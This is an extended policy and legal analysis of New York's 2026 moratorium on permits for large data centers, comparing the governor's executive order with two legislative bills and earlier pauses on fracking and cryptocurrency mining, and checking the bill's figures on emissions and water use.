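In most of upstate New York, a facility that could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of air pollution and needs a full air permit. A developer could stay under that level with cleaner engines, batteries or a legal limit on running hours, but DEC would normally have to set that limit. It would therefore be fairly easy for a 50 or 60 MW center in an old factory to avoid the pause, but hard for a campus of several hundred megawatts. The Massena complex, with its 316 diesel generators, could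 hardly avoid needing an air permit.

The one-year bill has a smaller gap because it also freezes ministerial approvals, including DEC's registrations of many smaller sources of air pollution. Almost any new building of this size disturbs more than an acre of ground, so it needs coverage under DEC's general permit for stormwater from construction sites. If that coverage counts as a "form of approval", the bill would stop nearly every new large data center. A developer who only refits an existing building might still be able to proceed.

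Under the three-year bill, a project could proceed during the pause only if it needed no approval from anyone. That is almost impossible for a new building and unusual even for a conversion, because rewiring a warehouse normally requires a building permit.

A former bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake shows how hard conversions can be to classify. The Greenidge plant generates its own electricity and already runs more than 20,000 computers. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the plant's owner, which has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants another 200 MW from the grid to turn the site into an AI data center. DEC wouldn't tell Misdary whether the order covers the plan. A spokesperson confirmed only that the department had received no new application about the change of use. If Vulcan can fit the new computers into its existing buildings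 and work within its existing permits, DEC may have nothing to put on hold.

### Lansing

TeraWulf, a data center developer based in Maryland, wants to build a 300 or 400 MW center at a retired coal plant in Lansing, on Cayuga Lake. It is one of about 20 projects that the order put on hold, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026), although the order doesn't stop the town from continuing its own review.

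TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, said the order "does not change our expectations" for a project that was always going to take years, and that the local review would continue, according to Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026). Opponents replied that TeraWulf had made little progress in that review. The planning board had found its plans incomplete in April, and by July its main success was a favorable zoning decision.

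On April 13, DEC allowed an affiliate, Cayuga Operating Company, to take up to 1,008,000 gallons a day from the lake until April 2031, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026). The newspaper's July report that the site had no approved permits was therefore not quite right. The permit is for system maintenance, sump pumping and dust control, and doesn't mention cooling computers.

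That permit could matter a lot under either bill. Opponents say the data center would use up to 700,000 gallons of lake water on very hot days, which is less than the permit already allows. TeraWulf's affiliate could ask DEC to add cooling to the permitted uses and argue that this is an exempt "modification". The order is probably stricter here, because DEC would be making a discretionary decision about data center construction. Langlais also said TeraWulf was considering generating power at the site. Burning gas there would almost certainly require a new air permit, which the order would delay.

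The town of Lansing has been a bigger obstacle to TeraWulf's data center than the state. In November 2025, the Town Board withdrew a proposed moratorium on large developments without discussion (*Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2025). TeraWulf's lawyers had demanded the withdrawal and called for town officials to resign (*TeraWulf attorneys call for resignation of Lansing officials, withdrawal of moratorium*, Tompkins Weekly). By the end of September 2026, most board members were leaning toward a permanent ban on data centers (*Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point*, staff report, 2026).

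Two groups of opponents have sued TeraWulf and the town's Board of Zoning Appeals under Article 78, the part of New York's civil procedure law that lets people challenge government decisions. TeraWulf first told the town that the center was a scientific research facility. The board rejected that description but later accepted the project as "general processing", a term the zoning code doesn't define. The groups want a court to overturn that decision, and their lawyer told The Cornell Daily Sun that the case would continue despite the order.

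TeraWulf could repeat its first argument at the state level, since the executive order exempts facilities used primarily for research. The company has described the project as a "research and technology hub". But a local board has rejected a similar claim, which should make DEC skeptical.

### STAMP

The other large dispute is in Genesee County, where Stream Data Centers wants to build at the Western New York Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), next to the territory of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation.

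In July 2025, before any state pause affected this project, the Nation sued over Stream's first proposal, arguing that the county's development agency had approved it and awarded $472 million in tax breaks without a proper environmental review. Stream dropped that proposal and submitted one 60 percent larger in December, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026). Nation members, the Sierra Club and the Orleans County Legislature then urged DEC to lead the new review.

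The local process continued anyway. Draft findings from the Town of Alabama (2026), dated May 27, draw on a January 2012 environmental statement for the whole park. That statement is a weak basis for judging a data center of this kind because it predates the current demand for AI computing by more than a decade. The executive order doesn't require the town to start again.

This also casts doubt on a claim by another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, whose *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the order temporarily bars environmental reviews of individual data centers. That may be true where DEC leads the review, but local boards often lead, and the order does not apply to local decisions.

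The order's effect on Stream's permits is uncertain. On the day Hochul signed it, Barnhart, a legislator in neighboring Monroe County, wrote in *Let's Talk About STAMP* that the order appeared to include the project but that advocates weren't sure. If Stream needs a discretionary DEC permit and its application wasn't complete by July 14, DEC has to hold the application.

The day before the order, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced it would sell its land at STAMP to Stream for $142 million. The deal is still going ahead, but regulatory issues have pushed the closing deadline to March 31, 2027, according to WSKG's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). Stream had already committed more than $21 million. Plug Power's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, said New York could protect its grid and taxpayers "without slowing projects already underway".

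The new deadline falls more than three months before the order's first anniversary. Unless DPS finishes early, Stream may have to choose between buying the land without its state permits and asking for more time.

### Whether the governor can pause permits by order

The Lansing and STAMP lawsuits challenge local decisions. A developer who challenged the executive order would have to argue that Hochul had exceeded the governor's powers. In July, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said that the scope of those powers was unsettled and that it was uncertain whether anyone would sue.

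A developer could argue that the order intrudes on the legislature's power. State law already sets out how DEC must handle permit applications, including how quickly it must decide whether they are complete. A governor can suspend laws during a declared disaster, but Hochul's order does not rely on a disaster declaration. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down Governor Hugh Carey's order requiring certain state employees to disclose their finances, because it went beyond what the legislature had authorized. A developer could also argue that Hochul was making law herself when she set the threshold at 50 MW, just after the legislature had voted for 20 MW.

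The state's best reply is that DEC works for the governor and she is only telling it what to do first. SEQRA requires agencies to consider environmental effects before they approve a project, and it allows them to study a whole class of projects at once. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the same court upheld an order directing state agencies to help register voters, because the order carried out a policy the legislature had already adopted. New York also withheld fracking permits for years while it completed a similar study.

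The state's position is stronger because the order exempts complete applications. Once an application is complete, the law sets deadlines for DEC's decision. Before that, DEC has more freedom to ask for information. But the law also limits how long DEC can take to tell an applicant whether an application is complete, usually to 15 days. If an applicant had submitted everything the ordinary rules require and DEC still refused to call the application complete, the applicant would have a good legal case. The order is probably lawful if the delay is short, but it gets harder to defend the longer the study takes.

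Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether the order amounts to a regulation, which an agency normally has to publish for public comment before adopting. The 50 MW threshold and the list of exemptions look like a general rule. But New York's rulemaking law applies to agencies and excludes the governor, and the order delays decisions without changing the standards for making them. A developer might do better to challenge how DEC applies the order.

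The cutoff date will also seem arbitrary to some applicants. If DEC declared one project's application complete on July 13 and was about to do the same for an identical project on July 15, only the first could proceed. Courts usually tolerate this kind of unfairness because any cutoff creates it.

These objections to the governor's power would not apply to either bill. The legislature can change DEC's procedures. It can also limit what towns approve, because towns get their zoning powers from the state.

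### Claims by property owners

A developer who has already spent heavily might claim a vested right to finish the project under the old rules. In New York, the developer generally must have a valid permit and have done substantial construction and spent substantial sums in reliance on it. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), the state's highest court sided with a developer whose building permit the town had revoked after work began.

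Neither TeraWulf nor Stream seems close to meeting that test. TeraWulf had a zoning decision but no approval to build, and Stream's $21 million went toward a land purchase. The owner of a nearly finished center who couldn't get a certificate of occupancy under the three-year bill would have a much stronger claim. A court might well read the bill narrowly to avoid blocking the certificate.

Owners could also argue that a long freeze takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In the leading case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. It refused to treat every temporary ban as a taking and told courts to weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. But it suggested that a moratorium of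 more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

The three-year bill's pause would last at least 39 months, seven months longer than the one at Lake Tahoe. The state could point out that owners could still build a factory, a warehouse or a data center of less than 20 MW, among many other uses, whereas the Tahoe ban stopped nearly all building on the affected lots. Most owners who sued would probably lose. Those who had bought a site suitable only for a large data center would have the best chance, especially if the agencies kept missing their target dates.

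### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025 (The Highland County Press, *New York governor urged pull plug AI data centers*), but a president can't cancel a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or a valid regulation under one. In the same order, Trump asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

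A developer might have a stronger argument under existing energy law, though still a weak one. The developer could argue that a state freeze interferes with federal control over how large users connect to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. In June 2026 it ordered NYISO and New York's transmission owners to justify how they connect large users, according to Phillips Lytle. But none of the three pauses stops NYISO from studying or approving a connection, and a right to connect to the grid doesn't include a right to build.

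A more specific argument rests on the Clean Air Act, the federal law under which DEC issues some air permits. It gives an agency one year to grant or deny a complete application for certain major new sources of pollution. The executive order avoids most of the problem by exempting applications that were complete before July 14. The three-year bill doesn't, so a complete application for a large center with many generators could wait at DEC for more than three years. The state could respond that the act lets it set stricter standards than the federal ones. That might justify denying the permit, but it is harder to see how it would justify failing to decide.

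## New York's earlier pauses on fracking and cryptocurrency mining

New York has twice stopped issuing permits to a controversial industry while DEC studied it. The first pause, on fracking, a method of drilling for natural gas, lasted nearly seven years and ended in a ban. The second, on certain cryptocurrency mines, expired after two years, before DEC had finished its study. In *Will New York State Kill Data Centers*, a column for the Niagara Falls Reporter, Farina (2026) warns that data centers could follow "a similar path to the ban on fracking". The cryptocurrency pause is in some ways the closer precedent, since Kelles wrote it and Krueger cosponsored it.

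### Fracking

High-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping large amounts of water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release gas. In 2008, drillers wanted to use it in the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation under Pennsylvania and southern New York. DEC's generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) for gas drilling reviewed the whole activity instead of a single well. But it dated from 1992 and didn't cover the new method, so Governor David Paterson told DEC to update it.

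DEC settled the scope of the study in February 2009 and published a draft that September, according to the timeline in Governor Paterson's *Executive Order No. 41* (December 2010). The draft drew more than 13,000 written comments. DEC published nothing further in 2010, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's *Update on the Status of Marcellus Shale Development in New York* (2011).

The legislature lost patience and passed a moratorium that would have ended on May 15, 2011. Paterson vetoed it, partly because it would also have stopped conventional wells, and issued the executive order instead. ProPublica's *Executive Order Suspending Fracking Brings Little Change* describes the order as a suspension until after July 1, 2011, and notes that DEC had already stopped issuing these permits.

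The order doesn't mention July 1. It required DEC to publish a revised draft around June 1, 2011, and take comments for at least 30 days, which is probably where the July date came from. According to the order, SEQRA, the state's environmental review law, barred DEC from issuing permits until it completed the final study. In a 2017 appeals court decision on fracking, Judge Mulvey likewise described the order as a ban on permits until the study was complete. The order set no deadline for completing the study.

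DEC finished its *Revised Draft Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2011) on September 7, 2011, about three months late, according to the cover page. The agency proposed rules for drillers three weeks later. The law firm Winston & Strawn headlined its summary *New York Prepares to Allow High-Volume Fracking* (2011), which was a reasonable reading at the time.

The process then slowed again. The two drafts drew more than 260,000 comments. In 2012 DEC asked the state Department of Health to review the health risks, and the proposed rules lapsed early the next year because that review was unfinished. In December 2014 the health department recommended prohibiting fracking, according to Babst Calland's *New York Issues Final Environmental Review on High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2015), and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban. DEC published the final study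 on May 13, 2015, and made the ban official on June 29. The whole process took nearly seven years, according to another note from the same law firm, *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale*.

DEC based the ban on environmental harm that it thought no rules could prevent and on what its findings, quoted by the environmental group Riverkeeper, called "uncertainty regarding the science". Commissioner Joe Martens called prohibition "the only reasonable alternative", according to WGXC's *State officially bans high-volume hydrofracking* (2015). An article in the National Law Review objected that the ban rested on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk". The objection has some force, because the state had paused permits to resolve the uncertainty and, after seven years, cited the remaining uncertainty as a reason never to issue them.

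In April 2020 the legislature wrote the ban into law as part of the state budget, so a later governor can't lift it just by having DEC reverse its findings. In late 2024 Hochul signed another of Kelles's bills, which extended the ban to fracking with carbon dioxide instead of water. Fracking has been illegal in New York for more than a decade, although Farina says it is in "a limbo state".

Gas companies lost money and had little success in court. Norse Energy, which held leases on more than 100,000 acres in New York, filed for bankruptcy in December 2012. Its trustee later asked a judge to make the state finish the study, but the judge dismissed the case in 2014, ruling that the trustee had no standing to sue. In *Beardslee v. Inflection Energy* (2015), companies argued that the pause had extended their leases because it was an event beyond their control. New York's highest court disagreed,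 so leases could run out while the companies waited for permits. A developer with an option to buy a data center site could face the same problem, depending on the contract.

### Cryptocurrency mining

The cryptocurrency law, New York State Senate bill S6486D, was much narrower. It dealt with old power plants that owners had revived to run bitcoin mines. Kelles wrote it and Senator Kevin Parker sponsored it in the Senate, according to the environmental group EWG (2022). Hochul signed it in November 2022.

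For two years, DEC could not issue a new air permit to a fossil-fuel power plant that supplied a cryptocurrency mine "behind the meter", meaning directly rather than through the grid. The ban applied only if the mine used proof of work, the energy-intensive method behind bitcoin. DEC could still renew an existing permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The law did not affect mines that bought all their power from the grid or anyone who had applied before it took effect.

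The law therefore didn't touch the two plants that had prompted most of the complaints, Greenidge on Seneca Lake and Digihost in North Tonawanda, near Niagara Falls. It could only stop others from copying them. *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022), an article on the Finger Lakes news site Fingerlakes1.com, said copycats were highly unlikely anyway because the market was so bad. Bitcoin had lost more than two-thirds of its value in the previous year. The pause quite possibly never stopped a project.

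The law also ordered a GEIS on all proof-of-work mining in the state, including mines that used grid power. DEC had to cover each mine's electricity use and the resulting emissions, as well as water, public health, and economic costs and benefits. The final version was due within a year, by November 22, 2023. That schedule was unrealistic because the law required 120 days of public comment on the draft and hearings in eight regions, which left about eight months to plan the study, write it and answer the comments.

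DEC missed the deadline by more than a year. In February 2024, 11 weeks after the final study was due, DEC was still taking comments on what the study should cover, and it settled the scope that April. A month before the pause expired, Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that there was still no study. It wanted Hochul to give DEC the resources to finish. The pause ended on November 22, 2024, and a draft of the study appeared in May 2025.

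According to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025), the draft identified 11 mining operations and estimated that they emitted 3 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year. DEC didn't know how much power the mines used, because they don't have to report it. DEC assumed that all 11 used proof of work and ran at full capacity, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of actual emissions. A data center study could produce equally rough estimates unless operators have to disclose their electricity use.

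The draft listed policies the state could adopt, from disclosure rules and zero-emission power requirements to an outright ban. In October 2025, Earthjustice and 27 other groups were urging DEC to finalize the draft, according to Reinvent Albany (2025), a government watchdog group. DEC doesn't appear to have done so. The law has led to neither a ban nor new rules in the four years since it took effect.

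Kelles tried to revive the pause with a February 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, that would have extended it until one year after DEC completed the study. The bill had no other sponsor and no Senate version, according to the New York State Assembly's *A05353 Summary*. It never left committee, and the Assembly killed it that July by striking its enacting clause (BillTrack50's *NY A05353*). A year later Kelles was sponsoring the three-year data center bill, which also ties the end of the pause to finished work, a lesson she probably drew from the cryptocurrency law.

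### What happened to Greenidge

Greenidge's dispute with DEC over an air permit lasted throughout the two-year pause but had almost nothing to do with it. The company had applied to renew the permit in March 2021, long before the pause took effect. DEC denied the renewal in June 2022 under the state's 2019 climate law, which requires agencies to consider whether a permit would interfere with state limits on greenhouse gases.

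The plant kept running on its old permit while DEC reviewed the denial. DEC upheld it in May 2024, and Greenidge went to court. *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (Dinolfo, 2024) annulled the denial eight days before the pause expired. The judge agreed that DEC could refuse a permit on climate grounds. But DEC had stopped once it found a conflict with the limits, and the judge ruled that the agency also had to consider whether there was a good reason to let the plant run anyway.

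Greenidge and DEC settled in November 2025. Greenidge agreed to emissions limits and reporting requirements as conditions of a renewed permit, and DEC accepted that these limits would satisfy the climate law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*. Earthjustice attacked the deal as a five-year "free pass" in *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal*. The state obtained the new conditions through the climate law rather than the pause on cryptocurrency mining.

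The bitcoin market has been a bigger threat to the company than DEC. Mantius (2026) reported in August, in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers*, that mining a bitcoin cost the company 171.5 percent of the coin's value in the first half of 2026, up from 71.4 percent a year earlier. It also had a $33.1 million loan due in October that it couldn't repay without new investors. Those investors want its access to the grid. The company, now called Vulcan, has asked for 260 MW in all and has approval for 60 MW.

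The 2022 law would not stop this plan even if it were still in force, because it applies only to plants that supply cryptocurrency mines. Lisa Perfetto of Earthjustice told Misdary that there isn't much difference between running a data center and mining digital currency. That is largely true for the neighbors, and a pause that covers only one use of the computers can easily become outdated as that use changes. The three-year bill avoids this mistake by defining data centers more broadly.

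The state pause did not stop Digihost from starting full-time mining in early 2023 at a gas plant in North Tonawanda. The plant had previously run at no more than 4 percent of its annual capacity. Earthjustice says the company expected to emit 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than double the plant's total emissions over the previous seven years. In July 2024, the North Tonawanda city council passed its own two-year moratorium on mining.

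### Fixed terms and finished studies

| | Fracking | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the study | Revised draft by June 2011; no deadline for the final | Final by November 2023 |
| What DEC delivered | Revised draft in September 2011; final in May 2015 | Draft in May 2025; apparently no final yet |
| End of the pause | Became a ban in June 2015 | Expired in November 2024 |
| Effect on companies | No permits; leases ran out | Existing plants kept running |
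| Result | Ban, later written into law | Neither a ban nor new rules |

Each pause would have gone very differently under the other's rule for when to end. If Paterson had signed the fixed-term fracking bill, the moratorium would have expired nearly four months before DEC finished even the revised draft, although SEQRA might still have held up permits. If the cryptocurrency law had lasted until DEC finished its study, the pause would apparently still be in force, more than two years after it actually ended.

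Neither design made DEC finish on time. The choice mainly determines who is harmed when a study is late. Residents face new projects without the rules they were expecting if a fixed term runs out first, while developers keep waiting if the pause lasts until the work is finished. The side harmed by the delay also has the most reason to press for the study, which is why environmental groups were demanding the cryptocurrency study while a gas company's trustee went to court over the fracking one.

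The three-year bill puts this risk on developers. If it became law in mid-2027 and DEC took as long as it did with fracking, the pause would last until about 2034 instead of 2030. The one-year bill puts the risk on residents, and its timetable is worse for them than the cryptocurrency law's. The cryptocurrency study was due a year before that pause ended, but the data center study would be due six months after its pause ended.

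The end of a pause matters less if other laws still let the state refuse or restrict a project, as the climate law did with Greenidge. It would matter more for a data center that runs on grid power and needs few state permits.

The fracking case is a poor basis for predicting a data center ban. New York had never allowed high-volume fracking in the Marcellus Shale, so DEC could prohibit it without closing anything. The state already has more than 100 data centers, and DEC would have to explain why new ones were intolerable when the old ones could stay. Many of the complaints about data centers also concern electricity bills, which regulators can address by charging the centers more. They have no comparable remedy for a contaminated aquifer. But the outlook for fracking was also favorable in September 2011, so developers can't assume that a long pause will end with the policy that seemed likely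 when it began.

The two earlier pauses are weak evidence of what a pause costs the state, because both industries were struggling for other reasons. The price of natural gas fell from more than $12 per million British thermal units in mid-2008 to about $2 in April 2012, so many New York wells might have been unprofitable even with permits. The cryptocurrency pause began during a crash in cryptocurrency prices. A data center pause during an AI boom could cost New York much more.

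The precedents are more useful for judging the schedule of Hochul's executive order. Hochul described a pause of up to a year, but readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) shows that the study still had only a draft scope in early November. After settling the scope, DEC took nearly eight months to publish a draft study on fracking and 13 months to publish one on cryptocurrency. If DPS settled its scope in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would publish a draft between September 2027 and early 2028, after the order's first anniversary and with public comments still to come. DPS may well be faster than DEC, because its draft scope deals mainly with how data centers connect to the grid. Campaigners object to that narrow scope, but it should make the study quicker to finish.

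## The environmental study the pause is meant to allow

The three-year bill assigns the study of data centers to DEC, the state's environmental regulator, while Hochul's order assigns it to DPS, whose expertise is in utilities. Many complaints about the review now under way stem from the choice of DPS. The bill is also far more specific about what the state must measure.

### What DEC would have to measure

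The New York State Senate's amended text tells DEC to count the state's data centers, record their size and location, and project their growth. DEC must then study:

- **Electricity:** how much the centers use, how much of it comes from fossil fuels, nuclear plants, renewables and imports, and how the centers affect the grid and customers' bills.
- **Water:** where it comes from, how much the centers use each day, how much they return and how much they lose to evaporation.
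- **Land:** total acreage, rezoned land, prime farmland, and land values and property taxes within ten miles.
- **Pollution:** greenhouse gases, air pollutants and water pollution (including heat) from each center, and noise at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile.
- **Electronic waste:** how much old equipment the centers discard, by type, and how they dispose of it.

DEC must also examine the effects on Indigenous nations and disadvantaged communities within ten miles of a data center. The state's 2019 climate law uses the term "disadvantaged communities" for places with heavy pollution or few resources. At STAMP, the study would have to cover the neighboring Tonawanda Seneca Nation.

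DEC may struggle to get these figures, as it did with cryptocurrency mines, because the bill doesn't make data center operators report anything. DPS could help with the electricity figures, since utilities know how much they sell. Figures on noise and electronic waste would be harder to get.

The greenhouse gas requirement has a drafting problem. It covers the gases "emitted by each existing data center", but a center that buys its power from the grid emits very little except when its generators run. Nearly all the emissions it causes come from power plants elsewhere. DEC would probably count those too, because the bill separately requires information on where the electricity comes from, but the text should have required DEC to count them.

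DEC may also base its growth projections only on data available when the law takes effect. The agency would not have to redo its work every time a developer joins or leaves the interconnection queue, but rules issued three years later could rely on an old forecast.

The public would get at least 120 days to comment on a draft, and DEC would have to hold an in-person hearing in each of nine regions, from western New York to Long Island. The final report could come no sooner than 18 months after enactment.

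DEC must then write rules to reduce the harms it has found, and the bill doesn't let it conclude that the existing rules are good enough. The new rules must minimize energy use, pollution, noise and water use "to the greatest possible extent", avoid burdens on disadvantaged communities and require some renewable power. No data center could meet the "greatest possible extent" standard if it were taken literally, because not building the data center would use less energy. DEC would presumably weigh costs as well and face lawsuits over how it did so.

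### What the one-year bill changes

Under the New York State Senate's one-year bill, DEC would still do the study and take comments for 120 days, but it would need to hold hearings in only five of the nine regions. The final report would be due within 18 months, up to six months after the freeze ends. Excluding the comment period, DEC would have about 14 months to collect the data, write the draft and answer the public. That is barely longer than it took just to draft the cryptocurrency study.

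The report would only recommend new laws and rules "as appropriate". DEC could still use its existing powers to adopt some of them, but the bill would not require it to.

On water, the one-year bill is in some ways stricter than the three-year bill. Within 90 days, the PSC would have to start designing a program, independent of the study, under which new large data centers pay to "fully prevent" water pollution, water scarcity and strain on sewage systems in their host communities. The study would also have to record the temperature of the water a center takes in and returns, which the three-year bill doesn't explicitly require. Other additions to the study include public subsidies and the health effects of dirtier air and water, but the one-year bill drops the review of land values and most of the questions about the grid.

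| | Three-year bill | One-year bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the study | DEC | DEC | DPS |
| Comments on the draft | At least 120 days | At least 120 days | At least 30 days, under SEQRA |
| Public hearings | Nine regions | At least five regions | Optional under SEQRA |
| Final report | After 18 months or more | Within 18 months | No deadline |
| What follows | Mandatory DEC rules | Recommendations | SEQRA findings |

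New York may conduct two studies at once. Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026), a response to Hochul's December 4 op-ed, praises her for indicating that she will sign the one-year bill. If she does, DEC will have to start its own report while DPS is still working on one that covers many of the same topics. DEC could reuse the data, but it would still have to hold the hearings and take its own comments.

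### The bill's figures on fossil fuels

The three-year bill opens with findings on why a pause is necessary. They cite almost no sources, but several of their numbers are distinctive enough to trace.

According to the bill, 56 percent of the electricity that data centers use comes from fossil fuels, and generating that electricity releases 48 percent more carbon dioxide per unit than the national average. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives matching numbers. It estimated the electricity use of 2,132 American data centers between September 2023 and August 2024 and the emissions of the power plants that supplied them.

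The bill repeats the numbers correctly, but they don't fit together well. Fossil fuels produced about 60 percent of all American electricity in 2023, so 56 percent is slightly below average, and it can't support the bill's claim that data centers "disproportionately use fossil fuels". The carbon figure could support it, but it is hard to reconcile with the first one. An average American kilowatt-hour released about 370 grams of carbon dioxide in 2023, so a figure 48 percent higher would be about 550 grams. If fossil fuels supplied only 56 percent of the power, each fossil kilowatt-hour would have to account for nearly all of that:

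550 g ÷ 0.56 = about 980 g

Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants about 430. Data centers would therefore have to get almost all their fossil power from coal, even though the country generates more than twice as much electricity from gas as from coal. Many data centers are in coal-burning regions, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Neither figure describes New York. Nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams supply most of the electricity upstate, where developers have proposed most of the large centers, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency puts the region's carbon intensity at about a third of the national average. But that average is also a poor guide to what a new data center would add. The dams and reactors already run about as much as they can, so for now gas plants would often have to supply the extra power. The choice of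 method makes a large difference for a 20 MW center running at full power:

| Assumed source of the power | CO2 per MWh | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average upstate mix | 120 kg | 21,000 metric tons |
| Gas plants | 430 kg | 75,000 metric tons |
| The bill's national figure for data centers | 550 kg | 96,000 metric tons |

The middle row is probably closest for the next several years. Presenters at the PSC's October 28 technical conference assumed that fossil plants would meet the new demand until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), an Earthjustice release. Earthjustice objected that the presenters hadn't properly examined renewables and storage, and on November 16 it asked the PSC for a second conference on those. The bill includes a related finding, which is a better argument for it than the 56 percent figure, that a data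 center that buys the output of a new wind farm may be taking power that would otherwise have let a gas plant run less.

National forecasts of data center emissions vary widely. A November report by the Sierra Club estimated that data centers on the grid could add 170 million tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026). Proposed gas plants that would serve data centers directly could emit up to 510 million more. Those totals are based on utility forecasts and developers' proposals, and the Sierra Club acknowledges that the forecasts include speculative and duplicate projects. Xiao, You and colleagues at Cornell modeled only AI servers in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers in the USA* (2025) and estimated 24 to 44 million metric tons a year between 2024 and 2030.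 The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different equipment, but the lower range seems a safer basis for policy than a list of everything developers have proposed.

### How much water data centers use

The bill's water figure is much too high. It says that a tripling of data centers nationwide would require as much water as 18.5 million households use, "just for cooling the servers". The number appears to come from Food & Water Watch, which estimated in 2025 that cooling AI servers could take 720 billion gallons a year by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million homes, but the bill leaves out the word "indoor". An average American home uses about 300 gallons a day indoors and out, so 720 billion gallons would supply 6.6 million homes for a year.

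The sponsors should have checked Food & Water Watch's number before putting it into a statute, because even the 720 billion gallons is hard to support. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projects that hyperscale data centers will consume 16 to 33 billion gallons on site in 2028. The Cornell group's estimate for AI servers is about 190 to 300 billion gallons a year, but most of that is water that power plants use to make the electricity.

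The amount any one center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building flows through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Evaporating about 0.4 gallons removes a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 20 MW center uses 480,000 kilowatt-hours a day at full power, nearly all of which turns into heat:

480,000 kWh × 0.4 gallons = about 190,000 gallons a day

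The center uses as much water as 640 homes, plus the water its operator has to drain regularly to stop minerals building up. It also uses as much electricity as 16,000 homes, so water is usually the smaller burden, although it can still be a serious one for a village with a small well.

Most centers evaporate less than that. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water on site and 176 million MWh of electricity in 2023, or 0.1 gallons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 20 MW center would need about 48,000 gallons a day. The Virginia legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that most of the state's data centers use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more.

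A closed-loop system circulates the same fluid between the servers and the cooling equipment. If fans then blow outside air over sealed pipes to remove the heat, the center consumes almost no water after the first fill. Microsoft said in 2024 that new data centers designed this way would each save more than 125 million liters of water a year, about 90,000 gallons a day. Fans and chillers generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather, but New York's cool climate reduces the difference.

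The term "closed-loop" can also be misleading. The pipes that touch the servers may form a closed loop while a separate tower outside evaporates water to cool that loop. The one-year bill defines a closed-loop system as one with "only make-up and blow-down losses, and minimal fresh water intake". Make-up water replaces what a system loses, and blow-down is the water the operator drains to remove minerals. An evaporative tower has both, so whether one qualifies depends almost entirely on the word "minimal", which the bill doesn't define. A limit in gallons per kilowatt-hour would be much easier to enforce.

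TeraWulf's project in Lansing would apparently do some of its cooling by evaporation but most of it another way. A 300 MW center cooled entirely by evaporation would need nearly 3 million gallons of water a day, and even opponents of the project expect it to use only 700,000 on very hot days. The three-year bill is right to call for daily figures, because an annual average would hide the use on these hot days, when towns also need the most water.

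Some plants near the Finger Lakes withdraw large amounts of lake water to cool their equipment and return nearly all of it, warmer. State permits have allowed the Greenidge power plant, for example, to take up to 139 million gallons a day from Seneca Lake, mostly for cooling. The main concern there is heat, which can harm fish and may encourage algae. The Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association has asked the PSC to study changes in water temperature and the effects on aquatic life, citing the plan for AI computing at Greenidge as a reason, according to *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers’ effects* (2026).

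### Backup generators and gas plants

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that people can breathe deep into their lungs. Permits are usually based on far more running time than an operator expects. The 50 MW of generators in the earlier example could emit 160 metric tons of pollutants in 500 hours. If they ran just for tests, perhaps 20 hours a year at full load, they could emit about 6.4 metric tons a year.

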